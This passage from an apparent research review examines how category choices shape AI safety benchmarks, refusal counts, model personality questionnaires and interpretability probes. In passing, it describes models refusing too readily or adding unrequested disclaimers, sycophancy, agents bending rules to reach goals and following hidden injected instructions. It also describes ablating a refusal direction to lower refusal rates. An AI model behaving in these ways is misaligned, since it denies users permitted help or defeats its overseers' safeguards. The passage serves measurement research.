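| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, and the largest margin was 0.03, for fraud. A benchmark's ranking of models on malware predicts its ranking on fraud nearly as well as another benchmark's fraud scores do. Most of these categories therefore seem to reflect a general tendency to answer harmful requests. The models with refusal removed strengthen that pattern, because they are likely to be unsafe in every category. Ranking reversals are also less likely, because changing the weights has little effect when all the categories rank models in much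 the same order.

For privacy, political campaigning and hate, however, benchmarks often disagree about which models are worst. Hate had one of the clearest signals of its own inside the three models Park and colleagues studied, so a category can look distinct in activations even when benchmarks measure it inconsistently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name alone, but a label that covers hate, harassment and violence could mean mostly slurs in one benchmark and mostly threats in another. Dividing such a label into narrower categories before comparing scores would be better.

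The choice of categories could matter much more for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks that covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and goal misalignment. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. A model that resists hidden instructions may still bend rules to reach a goal, so an overall ranking of these agents would depend heavily on how many categories covered each risk.

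Similarly, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates that about 59% of the variation in safety scores came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. But the analysis covered only five models and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a single combined score ranged from 0 to 0.88, so it could be nearly useless or quite good.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed the same after it weighted harm categories by how often they occur in real conversations. Sexual content, the most common of the four categories, received about 86% of the total weight. The result is evidence against ranking reversals only if the overall ranking stayed the same, because multiplying every model's failure rate by the same number can't change the order within a category. An unchanged overall ranking would be plausible if the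 same models did well in most categories. Real-world frequency is a better reason to weight a category heavily than the number of names someone gave it, though a rare harm can still be the most serious.

### People disagree about what a refusal is

Researchers need a definition of refusal before they can count refusals, and people disagree about borderline cases. Joad and colleagues collected replies to the 450 prompts in XSTest, and three of the researchers independently marked which replies were refusals. They disagreed on about 11% of the replies. Most of the disputed replies asked a clarifying question or gave partial help.

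The WildGuard classifier called three replies from the model refusals. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what kind of food the friend liked. In another reply, it said that as an AI it couldn't give specific advice about bed bugs, then offered general information. In the third, it objected to the question "Why are black olives so much weaker than men?"

WildGuard matched the annotators on 96.3% of the replies they agreed on, and matched the majority on 89.5% of all 450 replies. These figures imply that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed replies. This affects Joad and colleagues' steering results, especially those for the incomplete-request direction, which mostly made Gemma say that a request was unclear.

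Other studies draw the line in different places:

- *WildGuard* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if it redirects the user or helps with only part of the request.
- *Persistent Personas?* (2025) counts only an explicit statement that the model can't or won't answer. Mocking the question isn't enough.
- *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats everything short of full compliance as a form of refusal, including vague information from a model that never says no.
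- *XSTest* (2023) has a separate class for partial refusals. It also accepts a reply that rejects a nonsensical question as full compliance, so the reply about olives would not be a refusal under the benchmark's own rules.

Adding a middle category reveals the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two language models judged replies as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. On one benchmark, they gave opposite labels to only 4% of replies, but for another 21% one judge chose "ambiguous" and the other didn't. These disagreements made the model rankings unstable.

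Model judges may also err more often in one direction. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers checked 100 replies, chosen mainly because judges were likely to get them wrong. The researcher and the judges disagreed about whether the request had been met in eight cases, and in seven of them the judges had labeled a reply a full or partial refusal when the researcher considered it compliance. A model that often asks questions or adds caveats could therefore look safer on harmful prompts and more overcautious on harmless ones. Reporting clarifying questions and partial answers separately would show readers how much of a difference between models comes from these cases.

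### Human personality scales on language models

Psychologists often derive personality categories by applying factor analysis to questionnaire answers. This method uses the correlations between people's answers to many questions to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. It also estimates how strongly each answer depends on each factor. For example, if people who enjoy parties also tend to start conversations and like attention, researchers might name the shared factor extraversion.

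Researchers developed the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and HEXACO, the personality model that Jain and colleagues used to define three kinds of sycophancy, partly through factor analysis of data about people. But answers that correlate in people may not correlate in a language model.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested this on three GPT models from 2023 and 2024. They gave each model two questionnaires about 400 times: a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and one measuring dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They varied the randomness of the models' answers and compared the results with those of 365 people.

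The expected HEXACO factors fitted the human answers only moderately well. The same analysis gave impossible values for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. On the dark-trait questionnaire, neither model's answers were correlated in a way that would justify looking for factors. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered some questions identically every time, so the team couldn't analyze its answers. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the Big Five from OpenAI models' answers.

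An average score would have hidden all this, because anyone can average a model's answers to ten questions and call the result "agreeableness". But the test by Peereboom and colleagues has an important limit: factor analysis needs differences between individuals, and 400 runs of one model are more like 400 interviews with the same person. The model might have a stable personality that hardly varies between runs. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population.

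### Agreeing with everything

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one individual. They looked for response bias, a tendency to choose high or low answers whatever the question, using a questionnaire with two kinds of items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", suggests neuroticism, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", suggests low neuroticism.

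If a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5, it will look neurotic on a test with only forward-keyed items and calm on one with only reverse-keyed items. It will score exactly in the middle on a balanced test. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item.

Let $\theta$ be a model's trait and $b$ its response bias. On the same scale, its average answers are roughly

$$\text{forward} = \theta + b, \qquad \text{reverse} = 6 - \theta + b$$

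Individuals with higher forward averages will have lower reverse averages if individuals differ mainly in the trait, but higher reverse averages if they differ mainly in bias. Across almost 21,000 people, the correlation between the two averages was −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the models, it was +0.61 to +0.81.

Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. These percentages give mostly the same information as the correlations. If trait and bias are independent and noise is small, a bias share of $\pi$ implies a correlation of $2\pi - 1$, so a share of 85% corresponds to a correlation of 0.70.

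The finding concerns differences between models, so a group of models with nearly identical traits would have a high bias share even if each had a definite character. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, so questionnaires may work better on newer models. Still, a model that scores as "neurotic" in these data could easily be one that tends to agree with statements. Meyer and colleagues show that they can change a model's profile just by choosing different items. Any questionnaire used to define a category therefore needs a balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

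### A questionnaire written for models

Human traits may be the wrong categories for language models. Contreras (2026) tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He preregistered the study, recording his plan before collecting data. He wrote 300 items about behaviors that matter for chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

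Factor analysis produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests), boldness, and verbosity. All five reappeared in a separate analysis of the second half of the runs, and none closely matched a Big Five trait.

The list came only partly from the data. Contreras wrote the items to cover 12 dimensions he had taken from research on AI safety and evaluation, so a tendency outside those dimensions had little chance of becoming a factor. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19. He judged this too many, compared solutions with five to nine, and chose five. Still, the factors did not simply reproduce his dimensions, because one of them, responsiveness, combined items from 11 of the 12.

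He then checked whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior. The models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the five factors, and three language models rated all of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
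| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and judge models agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, but the models' own answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because human ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it well below average in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. The answers matched human ratings best on verbosity, although models whose answers indicated high verbosity didn't write noticeably longer replies.

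With only 25 models, the individual correlations are uncertain, and 20 everyday prompts may give a model few chances to be guarded or bold. But the confidence interval for the average correlation has an upper limit of 0.18, which rules out even a moderate overall match. The models' self-descriptions were also inconsistent across formats. When Contreras measured the same dimensions with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the two rankings of the models were unrelated.

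The questionnaire passed the usual tests of reliability but failed the test of construct validity. Its factors appear to categorize how models describe themselves, so researchers who want categories of behavior should derive them from behavior. Using another model as the judge may not reveal this problem, because self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's.

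### From self-reports to choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with human traits. They gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

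They analyzed each model separately, so they were testing whether a model behaved differently on runs in which it described itself differently. Such a link is hard to detect if a model's answers barely change between runs. Their experiment with personas is more convincing. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often they changed an answer to match the user's. The questions were moral dilemmas without a correct answer, so the result concerns sycophancy about opinions and may not apply to facts.

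In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured models' choices instead of their self-reports. They took 20 behavior patterns from human scales, such as financial risk, obedience and modesty, and wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two reasonable options. In some scenarios, the model chose what it would do itself. In others, it advised a user on everyday life, recommended a way to do a task, or did the task.

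The models' choices differed from their questionnaire answers about the same patterns by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested.

The choices also varied across the four settings. For a typical model and pattern, the highest and lowest settings differed by 23.4 points, about as much as questionnaire answers differed from behavior. Some of the apparent gap between self-report and behavior may therefore be a difference between settings, since questionnaire items are always about the model itself. A label like "risk-taking model" would be more useful if it specified whether the model is acting or giving advice.

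Liu and colleagues also computed a steering direction for each pattern, which they call a behavioral mode axis. Directions based on written reasons for a choice changed the intended behavior more cleanly than directions based on final replies. The latter could also make the model dismissive or careless. Both kinds of direction had the same label, so the choice of category doesn't determine the direction researchers find. The profiles were consistent when the team split the scenarios in half, but the number of patterns came from the human scales.

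### When the Big Five beat clusters from data

Deriving categories from data doesn't always improve them. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, compared the Big Five with clusters of personality words. They studied human language, not AI behavior. They took 2,818 adjectives from the research that led to the Big Five, used a language model to represent their meanings as vectors, and grouped them into six clusters. They made another set of clusters from how people used the words in a million Reddit comments.

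The Big Five described differences between Reddit communities better than either set of clusters did. Words related to conscientiousness were most common in the forum about ADHD, and words related to neuroticism in the one about marriage. Among the clusters based only on word meaning, one cluster of negative words accounted for over 83% of the adjectives in most communities, so the communities looked almost the same. The clusters based on Reddit comments did somewhat better but were also very uneven.

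The researchers also measured how well each scheme fitted 300 items from a personality questionnaire. The Big Five scored 0.312, and the two sets of clusters scored 0.308 and 0.297. These differences are small, and the comparison favored the Big Five because the researchers had chosen its words from scales in the same item pool.

The clusters probably failed because they grouped words by similarity of meaning. The tightest one contained "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which are all negative but describe quite different people. By contrast, the Big Five came from studying which traits people attribute to the same person. Similarly, the data-derived brain categories that did better than expert ones started from evidence about the brain. Clustering the names of language model behaviors could repeat the mistake made with the personality words, while clustering records of what many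 models do would at least start from evidence of how models behave.

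## How to test whether a finding depends on its categories

Most studies of refusal, harm or personality use one list of categories, so readers can't tell whether another list would have changed the findings. Researchers can test this by changing only the categories and keeping the model, layer and method fixed. They should decide beforehand which results would count against their claim, because almost any result is easy to explain away afterward.

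### Ways to change the categories

Researchers can relabel the same prompts, split or merge classes, leave a class out, draw a class's examples from another source, or form random classes of the same sizes as the originals. The table shows which results would count against each kind of finding.

| Change | Against a specialist unit | Against a single direction | Against a distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
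| Relabel the same prompts | Another unit ranks first | The new direction has different effects | One unit predicts the new class almost as well as many |
| Split a class | The unit responds to only one subclass | Ablating one subclass's direction spares the others | Each subclass has its own specialist unit |
| Merge two classes | The unit responds equally to the added class | The old direction works equally well on the added class | One unit covers the merged class |
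| Leave one class out | A unit chosen on the other classes doesn't respond to it | A direction from the other classes fails on it | One unit chosen on the other classes predicts it almost as well as many |
| Redraw a class from another source | Another unit ranks first | The old direction fails on the new prompts | The old set of units fails to predict the class |
| Group at random | Random classes yield equally selective units | Random classes yield equally effective directions | Random classes yield the same spread over units |

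Some of these results are stronger evidence against the label than against the mechanism. A "fraud" neuron that responds equally to malware may still be specialized, but for something other than fraud.

Relabeling is the cleanest test because the activations stay the same, so any change must come from the labels. The result can depend on who applies the labels as well as on the scheme. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) had two other language models relabel its clusters, and the rankings based on the new labels correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 with the original ranking. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which classifies failures of reasoning, people applied one category consistently, but an automated rater did not reproduce their labels. The paper recommends counting how many items fit more than one category and, if a labeler tries the categories in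 sequence, reversing the order.

Researchers can test whether a finding depends on the source of its prompts by collecting a category's prompts again from a different source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a direction for harmful requests can still rank new prompts well even when the cutoff for flagging them fails. Researchers can also rewrite prompts to keep the topic but change the reason for refusing, or replace the whole list of categories, as in the rerun of the Assistant Axis with traits instead of roles.

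Random groupings, like control tasks for probes, show what a method finds when the categories mean nothing. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the factors in language models' answers to a work-engagement questionnaire with those in people's answers. The average match was 0.859, but random matches averaged 0.764. For ten of the 37 models, the match was within the range expected by chance.

Grouping individual prompts at random is an easy baseline to beat, because the prompts in each group no longer share a topic. A stricter baseline keeps small subcategories intact and combines them at random.

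### How far two schemes agree

The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two schemes group the same items. Suppose each scheme divides eight prompts into two classes of four:

| | Scheme B: fraud | Scheme B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A: fraud | 3 | 1 |
| Scheme A: other | 1 | 3 |

The schemes agree on six of the eight prompts, but the index counts pairs. There are 28 pairs of prompts, and each scheme puts 12 of them in the same class. Six pairs are together in both schemes, three in each cell that contains three prompts. By chance, the expected number is $12 \times 12/28 \approx 5.14$, and the maximum is 12:

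$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared pairs} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}} = \frac{6 - 5.14}{12 - 5.14} = 0.125$$

The index is low because two schemes can easily agree on six of the eight prompts by chance. Of the 70 ways to choose four prompts for Scheme B's first class, 34 agree with Scheme A on at least six prompts if the class names can be swapped. The small number of prompts also lowers the index, which would be about 0.25 with 8,000 prompts in the same proportions.

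The index ignores class names, so it suits schemes whose names don't correspond. If both schemes have a class called "fraud", researchers can use Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance but takes the names into account. Kappa would be 0.5 here. Raw agreement can mislead when one class dominates (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). Two judges who each label a random 90% of replies "safe" will agree on about 82% of them.

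The index shows how demanding the relabeling test was, so a low value doesn't count against either scheme. When two schemes are nearly identical, a finding that holds under both has passed only a weak test.

### Training on one class and testing on another

In a transfer matrix, each row is a class used to train a probe and each column is a class used to test it. The diagonal shows how well each probe works on new examples of its own class, and the other cells show how well it works on the other classes.

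Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built such a matrix for Llama-3.3-70B. They used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on sycophantic lies and on statements the model made when told to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

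Poor transfer therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction. Suppose true and false statements differ by $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{a}$ in one class and by $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{a}$ in another, where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A probe that uses the first difference fails completely on the second class, but the average of the two differences works on both:

$$(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{a}) = 0, \qquad \mathbf{s}\cdot(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{s}\cdot(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{a}) = 1$$

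However, success after joint training doesn't prove that a shared direction exists. If the two differences are unrelated vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, their sum also works on both classes. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most dataset-specific directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction reduced that relative confidence.

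Leaving a class out separates these cases better, because a sum of unrelated vectors from the other classes won't work on the missing one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) left out each of 14 harm categories in turn to test whether a probe from one model still worked when mapped onto another model's activations. The mapped probe scored 1.00, compared with 0.51 for a shuffled control.

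Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lying scored 1.000 in all six transfers between geography, science and history, but the paper acknowledges that they may have learned a template shared by the prompts. Vocabulary can also make transfer work better in one direction than the other. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion probes transferred better from text without emotion words to text with them than vice versa. Researchers should therefore report both directions.

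It's tempting to skip all this and compare the probes' cosines. But an ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, even those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by the test data's covariance, $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A, \mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}}$$

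For example, the probes $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is 0.92, and the probes will give similar scores. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So when two sources produce nearly perpendicular directions for one concept, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found for images, researchers should check whether each direction works on the other source before calling the directions different.

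### Comparing whole arrangements

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems arrange the same categories. For each system, researchers make a table of the distances or similarities between every pair of categories, then correlate the two tables. The systems can be two models, or a model and a group of people, because the method doesn't require matching one system's dimensions to the other's.

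An ordinary significance test doesn't work here because the entries aren't independent, since moving one category changes its distance to all the others. The Mantel test repeatedly shuffles the categories in one table, moving each row with its matching column, and recalculates the correlation each time. In Geng and colleagues' comparison of personality traits, the tables had 73,920 pairs. The shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.0037, so the observed correlation of 0.765 was far outside the range expected by chance. The test has little power when there are few categories. Four categories, for example, have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.04.

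The Mantel test takes the list of categories as given, so it can't show what another list would have produced. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured the effect of changing the list using vowels, whose arrangement researchers can determine from sound recordings without a model. Pre-trained speech models matched that arrangement better than simple audio features did, by about 0.05 on the correlation scale. But this advantage differed by 0.146 on average between two random choices of five vowels, while changing the number of vowels made almost no difference.

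When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, scores rose by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations and 0.03 for the six strongest. Rankings were more stable than scores, with the rankings of all 27 representations correlating at 0.93 across two random choices of 14 vowels, but the correlation fell to 0.54 with five vowels. Behavior categories may not act like vowels, but researchers who use only a few classes should consider that their rankings may depend on which ones they chose.

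### Does the category mean the same thing in each model?

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a test measure the same thing in every group it compares. For a hidden trait $\xi$, such as openness, a common model of the answer to question $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Full invariance means that individuals with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

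Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on openness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Openness therefore explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and 6% in the model's.

Researchers usually test invariance in stages: whether the same questions belong to the same traits (configural), whether the loadings match (metric), and whether the baselines match (scalar). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that comparing groups' averages requires the scalar level or its equivalent for ordered answers. If two models have the same amount of a trait but one has a baseline half a point higher, that model will appear to have more of it.

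The same applies to safety categories. If one model refuses fraud requests because they are harmful and another refuses anything that mentions a bank, their fraud scores don't measure the same thing. Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that even an established index of human values fails it across countries. A score that partly fails can still be useful, but small differences between models are hard to interpret.

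### Trying every defensible choice

A multiverse analysis reports the result under every defensible combination of choices. Two category schemes, three contrast sets, two judges and three layers would give 36 results. A specification curve plots these results from smallest to largest and marks which choices produced each one.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used 15,840 combinations of published settings to search GPT-2 small, an old language model, for circuits that complete a sentence with the right person's name. A circuit is a set of connections said to carry out a task. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable circuit, 73% of pairs led to different conclusions. The most common conclusion (41%) was that early layers were responsible, and the next most common (28%) was that late layers were.

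Mahale's random baseline shows why group sizes must match. When he compared circuits of equal size, the real ones led to different conclusions in 27% of pairs and the random ones in 42%. When he pooled circuits of all sizes, the real ones looked less stable than the random ones, whose conclusions differed in 68% of pairs. This happened because large random circuits touch every part of the model, so they all lead to the same conclusion. Mahale didn't change the task, so the results don't show how much a different category would have added.

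Other multiverses are less discouraging. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyzed a study that used language models to classify text and found that the effects mostly stayed in the same direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* included a specification curve in a safety evaluation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) proposes a useful summary, the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable setup leads to a false conclusion. Researchers can calculate this probability only when they know the right answer.

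### From a fraud direction to a narrower claim

Suppose a team claims that a model has a "fraud direction" (the results here are invented). The team starts with CatQA's "fraud and deception" category, which covers identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. It has 20 prompts for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, so these five give it 100 fraud prompts. The team computes the direction as the difference in means between the fraud prompts and ordinary instructions. The direction separates new fraud prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.98, and adding it causes the model to refuse.

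The team first tests the direction on malware prompts, where it scores 0.96, so it is mostly a direction for general harm. Following Park and colleagues, the team then recomputes the direction from matched harmful and harmless prompts and removes the general harm vector. The remaining direction separates fraud prompts from their matched harmless prompts with a score of 0.79.

Next, the team relabels the prompts. CatQA puts investment scams and financial fraud under "economic harm", but the fraud category used by Ma and colleagues includes investment fraud, Ponzi schemes and romance scams. When those two CatQA subcategories are added to the fraud class, the new direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the old one. Sampling noise can't explain the drop, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts under the old labels have a cosine of 0.85.

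The team then splits the class and builds a transfer matrix for four kinds of fraud, with general harm still removed:

| Trained on | Identity theft | Phishing | Counterfeiting | Investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Phishing | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Counterfeiting | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Investment scams | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

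Identity theft and phishing share something that counterfeiting and investment scams lack. To check whether the four kinds of fraud have a hidden direction in common, the team trains on three and tests on the fourth. The scores are 0.82 for identity theft, 0.83 for phishing, 0.56 for counterfeiting and 0.60 for investment scams, averaging 0.70. When the team repeats the test on 1,000 random sets of four CatQA subcategories, 21% do at least as well. By this measure, "fraud" isn't clearly more unified than an arbitrary collection of harms.

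The team noticed the link between identity theft and phishing only after seeing the matrix, so it needs new data to confirm the link. On prompts from another source, a direction derived from the two classes scores 0.81. Ablating this direction lowers the refusal rate for identity theft and phishing requests from 92% to 64%, while the rates for counterfeiting and investment scams change by no more than two percentage points. Ablating a random direction has little effect.

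The evidence supports a general harm direction and a narrower one for identity theft and phishing, but not a fraud direction. The narrower direction may represent impersonation, which the team could test with requests to pose as a police officer and with harmless impersonations, such as parody. The evidence would have supported the original claim if the left-out kinds of fraud had all scored around 0.85 and almost no random set had scored as high.

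### What the tests cost

More tests produce more false alarms. A transfer matrix for eleven classes has 110 off-diagonal cells. If each is tested at a 5% threshold, five or six would look significant on average even if nothing transferred. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses this problem for comparisons between models. It helps to plan a few tests in advance and to confirm any surprising result on new prompts.

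Splitting a category also leaves fewer examples per class, so a failed test on a small subclass may only mean the team had too little data.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a multiverse with many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that AI-generated multiverses could make it easier to pick a convenient result. Researchers should include only category schemes that someone could reasonably defend.

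Another objection is that a category can matter for policy even if the model doesn't represent it. Fraud, for example, harms people whether or not a model has a direction for it in its activations. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scores how much practical help models give with different types of fraud, which requires no assumption about their activations.

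The objection holds for such scores. Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measures, in which a hidden trait causes the answers, from formative ones, in which the items define the score, as a basket of goods defines a price index. A fraud risk score can be formative. Its designers have to justify its items and their weights, but they don't need to find fraud inside the model. But a developer's claim that removing one direction has made the model safe against fraud is about a mechanism, so it has to pass the tests.
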